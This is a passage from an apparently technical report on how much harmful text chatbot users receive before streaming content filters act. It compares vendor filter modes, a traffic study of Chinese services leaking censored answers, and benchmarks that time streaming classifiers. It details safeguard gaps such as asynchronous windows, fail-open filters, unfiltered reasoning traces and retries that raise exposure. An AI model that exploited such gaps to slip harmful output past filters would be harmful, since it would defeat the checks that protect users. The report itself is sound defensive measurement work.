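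According to the change log for its report, YouTube also publishes how many views its removed videos had received, in bands from zero to more than 10,000. A chatbot provider could use similar bands to publish how many harmful tokens users were shown in stopped answers. Those figures would omit answers the filter missed, just as YouTube's omit videos it never removed.

Like these rates, exposure rates can make a large amount of harm look small. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* argues that Meta's measure does this by using a huge denominator. If the tester in the earlier example added 9,000 prompts that produced only harmless answers, the share of answers with exposure would fall from 3% to 0.3%, but users would still see the same 4,200 harmful tokens. Publishing the total as well as the rate avoids this problem. According to the NZ Herald, YouTube declined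 to publish the total when it introduced its rate in 2021.

An exposure rate also depends on the rules used to judge harm. YouTube's rate rose slightly after the company tightened its online gambling policy in early 2025, but viewers were not necessarily seeing anything new. Two exposure figures are comparable only if the judges used the same definition of harm.

Providers can't replace sampling with complaint counts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) found only a weak correlation between the share of views that went to policy-violating content on a platform and the number of confirmed user reports. Complaints may be an even worse guide for chatbots, since a user who asked for harmful text has little reason to report it.

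### Whether brief exposure matters

A provider could object that a few seconds of harmful text do no real damage. The objection has some merit, since most people in the worked example would not have had time to read the harmful words, but whether it holds depends on the kind of harm. Cao and colleagues' experiment can't answer the question because they counted the frames that viewers would see and did not measure the effect on viewers.

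Some harms occur only if the user receives most of an answer. Half a program for breaking into a computer may not run, and a list of ingredients for a dangerous chemical may be of little use without the procedure. Anthropic reflected this in its tests with human attackers by not counting answers below a threshold of detail. For such harms, a filter that acts 60 tokens late may still prevent nearly all the damage.

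But a fragment may contain the one step that the user didn't know, and users can try again. Someone who collected a different 60-token piece in each of ten attempts would have 600 tokens, even though each attempt looked minor. In the video experiment, allowing an attacker to resubmit a prompt up to three times raised the average exposure from 2.53 frames to 8.28. Testers concerned about determined attackers should therefore measure total exposure across attempts as well as exposure per answer.

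Other harms need only a single line of text. A chatbot can reveal someone's home address in a dozen tokens, and a message urging a distressed person to hurt themselves can be even shorter. A user who comes across such a line unexpectedly may also be worse affected than one who asked for it.

Several such lines can fit into a short exposure. Suppose a user asks for ways to taunt a classmate, and the filter stops the answer after the fourth suggestion. The user has already seen four usable taunts, so stopping the rest of the list reduces the harm but doesn't prevent it. This could happen even with a filter that checks every token before release, like the one described in *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), if its risk score rose too slowly.

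When a few tokens are enough to cause harm, as with a person's address, the share of answers with any exposure matters more than the average number of tokens exposed. Cutting an exposure from 60 tokens to 20 achieves little if the address is in the first 20. For instructions that work only when complete, a judge can instead assess whether the text the user received would help someone cause harm.

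### Why a token count does not measure severity

Exposure measures how much harmful output reached users, but not how bad it was. In *Hard Questions*, Schultz (2018), then Facebook's head of analytics, described the total impact of violating content as the number of views multiplied by the impact of each view. Views are easy to count, but Schultz wrote that Facebook could not quantify the impact of each view, because there is no percentage by which terrorist propaganda is worse than an image of child abuse, or the reverse. Meta avoids this difficulty in its published measure by assuming that impact is proportional to views.

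Cao and colleagues make a similar simplification by counting a frame of mild violence as much as a frame of extreme gore. The 50 people who checked their automatic judge also rated the severity of what they saw, and their ratings agreed fairly well, but the exposure formula does not use those ratings.

Token counts can be misleading because length often has little to do with severity. Suppose one answer shows 60 tokens of mild insults and another shows 12 tokens containing a private person's address. By token count, the insults are five times worse. A tester could weight tokens by severity, but the weights would be a matter of judgement, and the address would rank as worse if its tokens were weighted more than five times as heavily as the insult tokens.

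Facebook sorted violations into categories and dealt with the most dangerous first. A tester can likewise report exposure separately for each category of harm, so that a drop in insults does not hide a rise in leaked addresses.

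## What product manuals say users may see before a filter acts

Many companies that build chatbots get both the model and its filter from a larger firm. That firm's manual explains when the filter checks each piece of text, so readers can estimate how much harmful text a setting could let through. Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and NVIDIA each offer a cautious setting that checks text before releasing it and a faster one that releases it first. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA give a figure for how much text the faster setting can release before the filter responds.

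### Microsoft's two streaming modes

Azure OpenAI is a Microsoft cloud service that lets companies use OpenAI's models in their own software. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes two ways to stream an answer. The default mode checks each chunk of text before releasing it and sends an error in place of any chunk that fails. Microsoft does not give the chunk size.

The other mode, the Asynchronous Filter, is a form of parallel filtering. Microsoft warns that users may see harmful text that the default mode would have stopped. Microsoft guarantees that the filter's signal will arrive "within a ~1,000-character window of the policy-violating content", and the stream then stops.

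A thousand characters is about 250 tokens, or 190 words, and takes ten seconds to appear at 25 tokens a second. The 180 harmful tokens in the earlier worked example come to about 720 characters, so the guarantee would allow the entire answer to reach the user before the signal was due.

The guarantee limits how late the signal can be, so it offers no protection when the filter misses the harm. Microsoft also does not say whether the window starts at the first harmful character or at the passage that triggered the filter, which could be far apart in an answer that turns harmful gradually.

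The customer's settings determine what counts as a violation. The filter rates hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content as safe, low, medium or high in severity. By default it blocks only medium and high, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*. A tester with a stricter policy would find low-severity text reaching users in both modes, however fast the filter runs.

Even in the default mode, a request "still completes without content filtering" if the filter is down or too slow, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response has the usual success code, and only an error message inside it shows that the filter did not run. Microsoft advises developers to check for this message. If an application does not check for it, users could see a harmful answer in full, even without streaming.

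Without streaming, the system normally returns no text when a filter blocks an answer. Microsoft notes that, in rare cases, it can return part of a longer answer.

### A blocked answer, message by message

Microsoft's manual includes the messages from an answer that the Asynchronous Filter blocked. The user had asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, for the lyrics to the Beatles song "Hey Jude". One of Azure's filters looks for protected material, meaning known texts such as song lyrics and news articles. The messages arrived in this order:

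1. The service reported that the prompt was safe.
2. The lyrics arrived one token at a time, with no verdict attached.
3. A message with no new text rated characters 65 to 1056 as safe for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence.
4. Another message reported protected material in the same range and ended the answer.

Microsoft's service returns three offsets with each verdict, which are positions counted in characters from the start of the prompt. `start_offset` and `end_offset` mark the text the verdict covers, and `check_offset` marks how far the service has fully checked the text.

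In this answer, `start_offset` and `check_offset` were both 65, which appears to be where the prompt ended and the lyrics began, and `end_offset` was 1056. The verdict therefore covered about 1056 − 65 = 991 characters, or about 250 tokens. The count is approximate because Microsoft describes the offsets as "low-granularity". The user's application had already received all of this text, because Microsoft attaches verdicts only to text it has sent.

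In the third message, `check_offset` was still 65, so the service had not finished checking any of the lyrics. An application could easily misread that message as clearance for the whole passage. The service returned its protected-material verdict in the next message.

A second sample shows a harmless answer of about 530 characters to the question "What is color?" The filter's last verdict arrived after the message that marked the end of the answer, so if it had been a violation, it would have come too late to stop any of the text.

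Showing lyrics before a filter flags them can matter to the customer, even though lyrics are not dangerous. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises to defend customers against copyright claims over what its AI services produce, but it warns that text flagged retroactively as protected material may not be eligible. Removing the lyrics from the screen would not necessarily restore that coverage.

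### From approved customers to everyone

Microsoft first planned to limit the faster mode to "approved, trusted customers" with suitable uses, such as summarising, search or chat, according to *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* (Zarfati, 2023). The stated reason was that users might receive harmful text that the filter would otherwise have stopped immediately.

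The restriction lasted about six months. In May 2024, Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* announced that the mode was available to all customers. The main manual kept listing the approval requirement for months afterwards, so a tester relying on it would have wrongly assumed that few products could use the mode.

Customers now have to judge the risk themselves. Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends the default mode for uses such as public chatbots in regulated industries. It suggests the Asynchronous Filter for internal programming tools and creative writing assistants, provided the application can remove text it has already displayed. The troubleshooting section says that harmful text may appear briefly in this mode before the filter flags it, and that this is expected behaviour.

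Azure stops the stream, but the developer has to write the code that clears the screen.

### OpenAI's Guardrails library

OpenAI's Guardrails is a software library for developers that adds checks to a model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* says that by default, all checks finish before the user sees anything. If the developer turns streaming on, the library still checks the user's request first, but it sends the answer immediately and checks it in parallel. OpenAI warns that violating content "may briefly appear before guardrails trigger".

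OpenAI does not say how long "briefly" is, or what happens to text already on screen. It also describes no middle option like Azure's default mode, which holds back text one chunk at a time. Developers who want the first words to appear quickly must therefore accept some unchecked text or build their own buffer. OpenAI recommends streaming only for low-risk applications where speed matters.

### Amazon Bedrock

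Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives developers access to models from several companies. Its two streaming modes resemble Azure's. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that buffers and scans each chunk before sending it, and an asynchronous mode that sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background. When the scan finds a violation, Bedrock blocks the chunks that follow. AWS gives no limit on how much text Bedrock can send before it starts blocking.

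Bedrock can also mask personal information, for example by hiding a social security number while leaving the rest of the sentence intact. Masking doesn't work in asynchronous mode, presumably because the information may already have reached the user.

Neither mode covers reasoning traces. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* states that the filters apply to model responses "excluding reasoning content blocks". A developer who displays the trace has to check it separately.

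For Bedrock's agents, the filter runs every 50 characters by default, or roughly every 12 tokens, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*. Developers can choose a longer interval, which makes the chunks larger.

### NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to a chatbot. Unless the developer turns streaming on, it checks the whole answer before returning it. With streaming on, it releases each 200-token chunk before checking it by default. The `stream_first` setting controls this order.

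Each check also includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, so that the filter can follow a sentence that crosses the boundary. The second check therefore covers tokens 151 to 400, of which the last 200 are new. It leaves out the first 150 tokens, so the filter could miss harm that depends on them.

A user can receive more than 200 harmful tokens even when the chunk size is 200. Suppose an answer turns harmful at token 190, and the 11 harmful tokens in the first chunk are too few for the filter to recognise. The system sends the second chunk, then checks it and flags the harm at token 400. By then the user has received 211 harmful tokens. With `stream_first` off, the system would have withheld the second chunk, and the user would have received only the first 11.

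One of NVIDIA's sample configurations uses chunks of 50 tokens, with 20 tokens of context. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need more context, and warns that checks on 128-token chunks may miss violations that span two chunks.

NVIDIA's descriptions of the timing also conflict. In the manual's diagram, the system collects 200 tokens, sends them all and then checks them. *Stream Smarter and Safer* describes tokens going to the user as the model writes them, with a check after every 200. At 25 tokens a second, the first arrangement would make users wait eight seconds for unchecked text. The second would avoid the wait but might let extra tokens through while each check ran. A developer would have to time the messages to find out which description is right.

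In the same post, NVIDIA says that checking each chunk ensures that partial answers don't expose unsafe content. That is wrong for the post's own sample configuration, which turns on `stream_first`. Elsewhere in the post, NVIDIA acknowledges that objectionable text might already have reached the user and makes the developer's application responsible for handling it.

### Alibaba Cloud

Alibaba Cloud's *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs* describes how developers can have their application check each segment of an answer before displaying it. The simpler method sends every N characters to the filter as a separate batch. The other method uses a sliding window. After every X new characters, the application sends the most recent N, so the filter checks new text together with the text just before it.

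Alibaba lets developers choose the window size and how often the filter checks the text. With a window of 200 characters and a check after every 50, the filter would read most of the text four times. It would have more context than with separate batches of 200, but would process roughly four times as much text. Alibaba also offers a faster service for developers who want each check to take less than 100 milliseconds, but recommends it only for separate batches.

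Alibaba tells developers to stop the model when the filter finds a threat, and either retract the harmful text already displayed or replace it with a prepared response. An application that checks each segment before displaying it may still need to retract text, because a later segment can reveal that an earlier one was harmful.

### The settings compared

In the table, the window is the amount of unchecked text a user may receive before the filter responds. "None" means the filter checks all text before release, but users can still see harmful text it fails to recognise in time.

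| Product and setting | Release mode | Largest documented window | Work left to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI, default | Checks each chunk first | None | Confirm that the filter ran |
| Azure OpenAI, asynchronous | Releases text at once | About 1,000 characters | Remove text already shown |
| OpenAI Guardrails, default | Checks the whole answer first | None | None stated |
| OpenAI Guardrails, streaming | Releases text at once | Not stated | None stated |
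| Bedrock, default | Checks each chunk first | None | Check reasoning traces separately |
| Bedrock, asynchronous | Releases text at once | Not stated | Check reasoning traces separately and do without masking |
| NeMo, `stream_first` on | Releases each chunk, then checks it | 200 tokens by default | Deal with text already sent |
| NeMo, `stream_first` off | Checks each chunk first | None | Handle the error message |
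| Alibaba Cloud | Checks each segment first | None | Choose the segment length, stop the model and retract earlier text |

### Permitted and actual exposure

These manuals describe what a setting allows, but not how often users see harmful text, which also depends on how often the model writes it and how soon the filter detects it. Suppose a homework helper and a role-playing chatbot both use Azure's asynchronous mode, and the model starts a harmful answer once in 100,000 requests to the homework helper and once in 1,000 requests to the chatbot. Both have the same 1,000-character window, but the chatbot would show users harmful text 100 times as often if the filter were equally slow in each.

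The vendors also don't report a typical delay. In Microsoft's harmless sample, the first verdict covered only 154 characters, so Azure may often check text well before the limit, but one sample isn't enough to establish how often.

Because developers choose the release mode, two products with the same model and filter can differ in what users see before the filter acts. On Azure, a bank's chatbot might check each chunk before showing it, while a writing assistant might show text without waiting for the check.

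The release mode can change between requests within a single product. AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration* lists the mode as an optional part of each request. On Azure, the mode belongs to a filter configuration, and developers can choose a different configuration for each request unless it includes an image. Azure uses its default filter for requests with images, so a user who attaches a photo may get a different release mode from the one used for the previous message.

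## What recorded traffic from live chat services shows

Finding out what a live service sends before its filter acts requires recording the messages as they arrive and comparing them with the final page the user sees. Ablove and colleagues did this in March 2025 with five Chinese chat services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao (from ByteDance), Kimi (from Moonshot AI) and Qwen (from Alibaba). When their filters blocked an answer partway through or at the end, all five services had already sent some or all of it to the user's device.

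### How the study worked

Three experts on Chinese information controls helped the researchers compile 80 politically sensitive questions. Each question had versions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, making 240 queries. An automated browser put every query to every service five times between 9 and 16 March, for 6,000 tests in all. It opened a new chat each time so that earlier questions could not affect the answer, and typed one character at a time, as a person would. The researchers kept web search on throughout.

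The browser saved only the final answer displayed on the page, so it missed any text that an error message had replaced. Ablove and colleagues therefore also recorded the messages the server sent to the browser. When these messages contained text missing from the final page, the researchers looked for the signal that had removed it.

### Where the services stopped a request

The services could block a request at the input stage, before searching the web or sending any part of an answer. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi returned an explicit error at this point. Doubao and Baidu-Chat did not, so the researchers inferred an input block when the service suggested a change of subject and sent no real answer. In some of these cases Doubao first sent a notice that it had finished "thinking", so the model may have done some work before the block. The recorded traffic does not show whether it did, but exposure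 is zero in either case.

Blocks at the search stage were less consistent. Baidu-Chat sometimes announced its search terms and then stopped without sending any results. DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat also blocked some requests after sending the search results but before the first word of the answer, so the user's device had already received a list of links. Kimi's server followed the results with an instruction to remove them, in effect retracting the links. Across all queries, Kimi returned an average of 27 links, Baidu-Chat 23.6 and DeepSeek 18.

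When a service blocked an output, some of the answer text had already arrived. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi interrupted the stream with an error, and the page replaced the text with a message. Doubao wrote most of an answer, stopped abruptly and added a refusal that looked like an ordinary reply. Baidu-Chat sent the whole answer but displayed only a fragment. The researchers ruled out a slow browser as the cause because certain queries produced the same cut-off in repeated runs.

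Qwen and Baidu-Chat sometimes left a complete answer on the screen and added a warning. Ablove and colleagues did not count these cases as blocks.

The final screen often doesn't show which of these things happened. DeepSeek's page showed no warning after an input block, so only the traffic showed whether the input had been blocked, the output had been blocked, or the model itself had refused. One stock refusal from DeepSeek's model, apologising that it could not answer, appeared 36 times.

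### The traffic beside the final screen

The paper shows one short exchange with Qwen alongside what the page finally displayed. Ablove and colleagues give two longer examples in their conference slides. The error code in the surveillance example is the one Qwen uses.

| Question | What the server sent | What the page finally showed |
|---|---|---|
| "Who is the leader of China?" (Qwen) | A complete answer of 34 words, naming Xi Jinping | A content security warning |
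| "Tell me about mass surveillance in China." (Qwen) | Search links, then about 120 words that broke off in mid-sentence | A content security warning |
| A question about the Cultural Revolution (Baidu-Chat) | About 250 words, with a summary at the end | The first 28 words |

In the surveillance example, the search results arrived first and included pages from Wikipedia, Human Rights Watch and MIT Technology Review. The answer followed a few words at a time. It had covered a police app in Xinjiang and had just reached street cameras when the server sent an error and the page replaced everything with the warning.

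The answer about China's leader is short enough to calculate its exposure. If the president's name was what broke the censors' rules, the onset is the seventh word, where the name begins. The service released 28 words from that point on, because the filter acted only when the answer was complete. Under an ordinary safety policy, the same answer has an exposure of zero.

### How much text reached the device

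The table gives the results for each service. The shares for Kimi, Qwen and Doubao follow from other figures in the paper.

| Service | Queries blocked at least once, out of 240 | Share of blocks that came at the output stage | Length of the output-blocked answers received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | 79% | Complete, though the page displayed only part |
| Kimi | 117 | 53% | Clearly shorter than complete answers |
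| DeepSeek | 88 | 62% | Nearly as long as complete answers, on average |
| Qwen | 62 | 26% | Nearly as long as complete answers, on average |
| Doubao | 14 | 11% | Too few to compare |

The number of blocks is a poor measure of how much text a service released. Qwen blocked 62 queries, most of them before it had written anything. DeepSeek blocked only somewhat more, but in most cases the device had already received part of an answer. These output blocks were most common on Baidu-Chat, with 396 in 1,200 tests. The reported counts and shares add up to about 800 output blocks across the five services, or roughly 13% of all tests.

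Ablove and colleagues infer from answer lengths that DeepSeek and Qwen had usually sent almost the entire answer before blocking it. This is probably right, but the comparison is indirect because it uses the average lengths of blocked and completed answers, which respond to different mixes of questions. If sensitive questions tend to draw longer answers, a blocked answer could be as long as the average completed one and still be missing a good part of its ending. DeepSeek's blocked answers also varied considerably more in length than its completed ones, so some must have stopped early.

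The length of text received also doesn't show how much forbidden material users were exposed to. The researchers did not mark where that material began in each answer, so nobody can calculate from the published results how late the filters acted.

DeepSeek blocked 73.5% of its answers at the output stage when it had completed a web search, compared with 11.7% when it had skipped the search. Search results might bring in names and events that set off the filter, or DeepSeek may have tended to search on the more sensitive questions. The study did not separate the two explanations. Kimi's rate was also higher with a search, at 19.9% compared with 9.1% without one. A tester who left search off could therefore get a much lower exposure figure than users would experience with it on.

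### The same query with different outcomes

Input blocks were almost perfectly repeatable. Qwen, for example, blocked the same 33 queries at the input stage in all five runs. Blocking varied more with the language of the question than from run to run. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions in both Chinese scripts but a largely different set in English.

Output blocks were much less predictable. Ablove and colleagues count 349 output-blocked queries, of which only 29, or 8%, met an output block in all five runs. The 349 must be pairs of a query and a service, since the study had only 240 queries. (The paper's breakdown of the 29 by service adds up to 32, so the exact figure is slightly uncertain.)

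The likely reason is that an input filter checks the same question in every run, while the answer checked by an output filter varies. A model's wording is partly random, so a sensitive name may appear in one answer but not the next. The exceptions fit this explanation. In every language, DeepSeek blocked its answer to "Who is the leader of China?" in at least four of the five runs, and that question is hard to answer without giving the leader's name.

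About 800 output blocks across 349 pairs is an average of 2.3 blocks per pair in five runs. A tester who tried each query once would, on average, have seen an output block for fewer than half of the pairs, which affects how many repeat runs a test needs.

The other runs matter for exposure too, because the filter may have missed some sensitive answers, which would then have reached the user in full and stayed on the screen. In other cases, the service may have blocked the request earlier, or the model may have written a blander answer that broke no rule. The paper does not report how often each occurred.

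### What journalists saw on the screen

Ablove and colleagues did not count or time the blocked answers that were briefly visible, and their browser saved the page only at the end. The best evidence of what a person could see before then comes from reporters who tried DeepSeek in January 2025, when its app became popular outside China.

Fortune's *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* (Meyer, 2025) described how DeepSeek wrote paragraphs about human rights violations against the Uyghurs, then replaced them with a line saying the subject was beyond its current scope. CNN's *DeepSeek is giving the world a window into Chinese censorship* (2025) found that DeepSeek erased a detailed account of events in Hong Kong either during the answer or just after it. Radio Free Asia's *How does DeepSeek answer sensitive questions about China?* (2025) also reported replies that appeared and then vanished.

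*What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?* (Li, 2025), written for the German broadcaster DW, gives the most detailed account. Asked in English whether Taiwan is a sovereign state, DeepSeek produced 662 words and deleted them seconds later. Answers about Xinjiang (677 words) and Tibet (about 800) disappeared within two seconds of completion. At 25 tokens a second, the speed assumed in earlier examples, 662 words would take about 35 seconds to appear, so most of the text was visible for much longer than two seconds. The article quotes several sentences from the deleted answers.

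Some deletions came sooner. When Li asked about the Tiananmen Square killings, DeepSeek began an answer and immediately deleted it. A service that checked only finished answers would not delete one that had just begun. The pattern fits a filter that ran while the model was writing and flagged some topics much sooner than others, although a few screen observations cannot show how it worked.

These reports are limited as measurements because the reporters picked topics they expected to cause trouble, asked a handful of questions and did not record traffic. But they saw the text on an ordinary screen, which shows that a user who had no technical skill and was not looking for hidden text could see it before DeepSeek blocked it.

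### Political filters and harmful text

None of this material was necessarily dangerous. Chinese regulators require AI companies to keep a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The lists are secret but probably include the names of leaders and events such as Tiananmen. An answer can trigger such a filter just by mentioning a name, regardless of what else it says.

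The block rates therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a chatbot would expose users to weapons instructions or abuse. The researchers chose questions to provoke political blocks, and ordinary users ask such questions far less often. A safety filter could also be slower than these censors were, because a program can match a forbidden name as soon as it appears, but a filter may need several sentences to recognise dangerous instructions.

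The study is more informative about what companies will tolerate. Chinese AI providers have strong reasons to avoid releasing forbidden text. In July 2023, the authorities reportedly ordered two AI sites to shut down for not meeting legal requirements. Even so, the five services sent text to users before they had finished checking it. Ablove and colleagues attribute this to pressure to compete with foreign chatbots. They did not test that explanation, but it fits the evidence that users dislike waiting. If companies facing legal penalties still release this much text early, a voluntary safety policy alone is unlikely to prevent it.

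### Changes since March 2025

The figures describe one week in March 2025. Baidu-Chat has since started offering DeepSeek's models, and the researchers warn in their slides that the leaks they found may not last. Later tests covered answers or screens without repeating the traffic recordings, so they can show whether text still disappears but not how much of it reaches the device.

Some studies used developer interfaces, where the blocks look different. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sensitive prompts to Qwen3 Max, a later Alibaba model, returned error 400, which it attributes to a filter that intercepts the prompt before it reaches the model. Qwen's chat page had used the same error number for input blocks in March 2025. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) put 646 sensitive topics to DeepSeek-R1 through its developer interface in February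 and March 2025, and some prompts likewise produced only an error message. If such a filter stops every sensitive prompt before it reaches the model, users see no sensitive output, but a company's chat page may follow a different sequence from its developer interface.

Later in 2025, DeepSeek's chat page was still removing text it had already displayed. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a request for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates. Several scientists' names appeared, but the whole list vanished as soon as the model began to write "Liu", the surname of the dissident Liu Xiaobo. The filter acted so quickly that users saw only one word forbidden under the censors' own rules, and the retraction removed more permitted text than forbidden text.

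The most recent observation is from 17 November 2026, when a research group put six questions about feminism in China to nine models in Spanish and Chinese. *The answers that disappear* (AIthropology Lab, 2026) reports that text appeared and then disappeared twice that night. In one case, the group asked DeepSeek whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. The model's reasoning was visible on screen as the model worked through five web pages and began to summarise them, including a report that the internet regulator campaigns against "extreme feminism". A refusal then replaced all of the text.

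The text that vanished in that case was intermediate output, since DeepSeek had not yet started its final answer. AIthropology Lab has a record of it only because someone saved the screen a few seconds after sending the question. The text was gone when they next looked, so they could not say how long it had stayed up.

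## Tests of how quickly filters react to labelled text

Recorded traffic can show how much text a service sent before it blocked an answer. To find out how late the filter acted, someone also has to mark where the harmful material began. Several research groups have built collections of stored answers with that point marked and use them to time filters.

### How the tests work

The tester feeds a finished answer to the filter one token or one sentence at a time, and the filter scores the text so far after each piece. The tester then compares the point where the filter first raises an alarm with the point labelled as the start of the unsafe text.

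If the alarm comes after the onset, the distance between them is the detection delay. If it comes before the onset, the filter interrupted text that was still harmless. If it never comes, the filter missed the answer. The tester also needs a set of harmless answers to measure false interruptions.

Stored answers make the comparison fair in one respect, since every filter gets the same words. A live model would write something different each time. Replaying text also takes little compute, so researchers can try many thresholds on the same answers.

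### Three ways to label the onset

Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a collection of about 29,000 prompts with answers, to train and test their filter, the Streaming Content Monitor. They had a language model split each answer into sentences and label each sentence as harmful or harmless. They then marked every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful, and left words such as "the" and "with" unmarked.

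The researchers had tried two other methods. One identified words that an uncensored model found much more likely than a safety-trained model did. The other used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to make an answer harmless by deleting words. The researchers read the labels from both methods and found neither set acceptable.

Li and colleagues also trained a filter on each kind of label, and the one trained on labels from the noun-verb-adjective rule scored highest (97.9, against 92.8 and 89.9). But that score measured how well the filter classified whole answers, so it doesn't show that the rule marks the right words.

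In a harmful sentence about burglary, the rule would mark even an ordinary word like "house" as harmful. Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, examined the labels by hand and found "substantial noise", according to its *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026). The company argues that harm often comes from a combination of words, so a single token may have no stable label. Ant Group was introducing a rival benchmark, but its objection follows from how the rule works.

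Alibaba's Qwen team instead asked people to mark the first sentence in which an answer became unsafe or "controversial", meaning that its harmfulness depends on the context or the policy. The team chose sentences because annotators agree poorly about individual tokens, according to its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). After discarding answers with inconsistent labels, the team had 813 ordinary answers and another 569 that included reasoning. These answers are part of a public test set called Qwen3GuardTest.

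Sentence labels are more reliable than token labels, but they don't show where in the sentence the harm starts. Discarding the inconsistent cases probably also made the test easier, because text that human annotators disagree about is likely to be hard for a filter too.

In Ant Group's benchmark, SingStreamBench, a language model, Kimi-K2.6, judges cumulative prefixes of each answer: the first sentence alone, then the first two together, and so on until it finds the text unsafe. The onset of harm is marked at the start of the last sentence added. This method can catch harm that only emerges when two sentences are read together, but it marks the onset too early if the last sentence opens harmlessly. People checked the labels of only 210 answers in the core set, while the larger version has 2,428 answers.

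An invented answer shows how much the method matters: "Opening another person's letters is illegal. If you still want to do it, wait until they leave the house. Then hold the envelope over steam." Suppose every annotator decides the harm starts in the second sentence, and a filter flags the answer at word 15, "until".

| Labelling method | Labelled onset | Verdict on the alarm at word 15 |
|---|---|---|
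| Harmful words, as in FineHarm | Word 10, "want" | Five words late |
| Harmful sentence, as in Qwen3GuardTest | Somewhere in words 7 to 19 | Inside the right sentence |
| Cumulative prefix, as in SingStreamBench | Word 7, "If" | Eight words late |

An annotator who thought the harm started with the steam would call the same alarm a false interruption.

### Good overall scores with poor timing

Ant Group designed SingStreamBench to test filters on answers that begin harmlessly, which are scarce in older collections. The company took questions and answers from existing safety datasets and kept only those whose labels all three judge models confirmed. It then used language models to build harder variations, arranged in six tiers.

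| Tier | User's request | Answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original | Original | Ordinary performance |
| 1 | Harmful | A refusal | Whether a harmful request alone sets off the filter |
| 2 | Original | A safe opening that continues safely | Whether the opening alone sets it off |
| 3 | Original | Background or a disclaimer, then the harmful answer | Whether a safe opening delays the alarm |
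| 4 | Background text, then the original request | Original harmful answer | Whether a complicated request confuses the filter |
| 5 | One harmful question among harmless ones | Harmless text, then the harmful answer | Both complications together |

The *SingProbe Technical Report* evaluates filters by AUC, the probability that a filter gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect filter has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The whole-answer version compares answers, giving each the score of its highest-scoring token. The token-level version compares single tokens and counts every token from the labelled onset onward as harmful.

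A filter can do perfectly on whole answers and badly on individual tokens. Suppose it gives 0.9 to every token of a harmful answer, including the harmless opening, and 0.1 to every token of a harmless answer. Every harmful answer then scores higher than every harmless one, so the whole-answer AUC is 1. But the harmless tokens in the openings of harmful answers tie with the harmful tokens, and a tie counts as half. If those openings contain half of all the harmless tokens, the token-level AUC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. In use, this filter would stop every harmful answer at its first word, however long the harmless opening was.

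Ant Group compared its filter, SingProbe, with several others. SingProbe is a small classifier that reads the activations of the model writing the answer. Alibaba's Kelp and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ also use activations. Ant Group rebuilt both with the same base model and training data as SingProbe, so their results compare training methods, not the companies' actual products. The Qwen team's Qwen3Guard-Stream is a separate model that reads the text. The averages below cover FineHarm and both versions of SingStreamBench.

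| Filter | Whole-answer AUC, average | Token-level AUC, average | Token-level AUC, SingStreamBench | Token-level AUC, FineHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelp, rebuilt | 0.991 | 0.919 | 0.909 | 0.951 |
| SingProbe | 0.989 | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.955 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, rebuilt | 0.988 | 0.948 | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Same classifier with plain training | 0.974 | 0.923 | 0.918 | 0.947 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (4B, strict) | 0.964 | 0.899 | 0.890 | 0.954 |

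Kelp has the best whole-answer score, but its token-level score is slightly lower than even the plainly trained classifier's. A company choosing a filter by its whole-answer score would pick Kelp and get worse timing.

The choice of data matters as much as the choice of score. The five filters' token-level scores differ by at most 0.01 on FineHarm, but by up to 0.07 on SingStreamBench. The harmless openings in SingStreamBench appear to reveal differences that are not visible on FineHarm, although the two datasets also label harm differently.

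The test setup favours SingProbe in some ways. Ant Group wrote the test, and two of the three datasets in the average came from its own pipeline. Kimi-K2.6, which marked the onsets, had also helped to label SingProbe's training data. Kelp's poor timing is harder to attribute to these advantages, since Ant Group trained the rebuilt version of Kelp on the same data.

Token-level AUC also doesn't measure delay. A low score could mean that a filter reacts too early, too late or erratically. Long answers contribute more tokens than short ones, and the score doesn't depend on any alarm threshold, so nobody can use it to work out how many harmful tokens a user would have received.

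### StreamGuard and a generous deadline

Kavumba and colleagues built their filter, StreamGuard, to predict harm before it appears. It helps to compare their training method with that of Qwen3Guard-Stream.

To label its training data, the Qwen team cut off each harmful answer after every token and had several models continue it. The team could label a token as the onset of harmful content only if at least 85% of the continuations from that point were unsafe or controversial. A judge model, considering only the text so far, also had to classify it as already unsafe. This second check stops the filter from learning to flag openings that only suggest harm is coming.

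Kavumba and colleagues deliberately left out the second check. They had four models each write four continuations of a partial answer, had a judge score all 16 for harm, and trained StreamGuard to predict the average score. An opening that leads into dangerous instructions but doesn't yet contain any can therefore score highly.

The largest version of StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of the 813 harmful answers from Qwen3GuardTest on time (about 753), flagged 2.5% late (about 20), and missed 4.9% (about 40).

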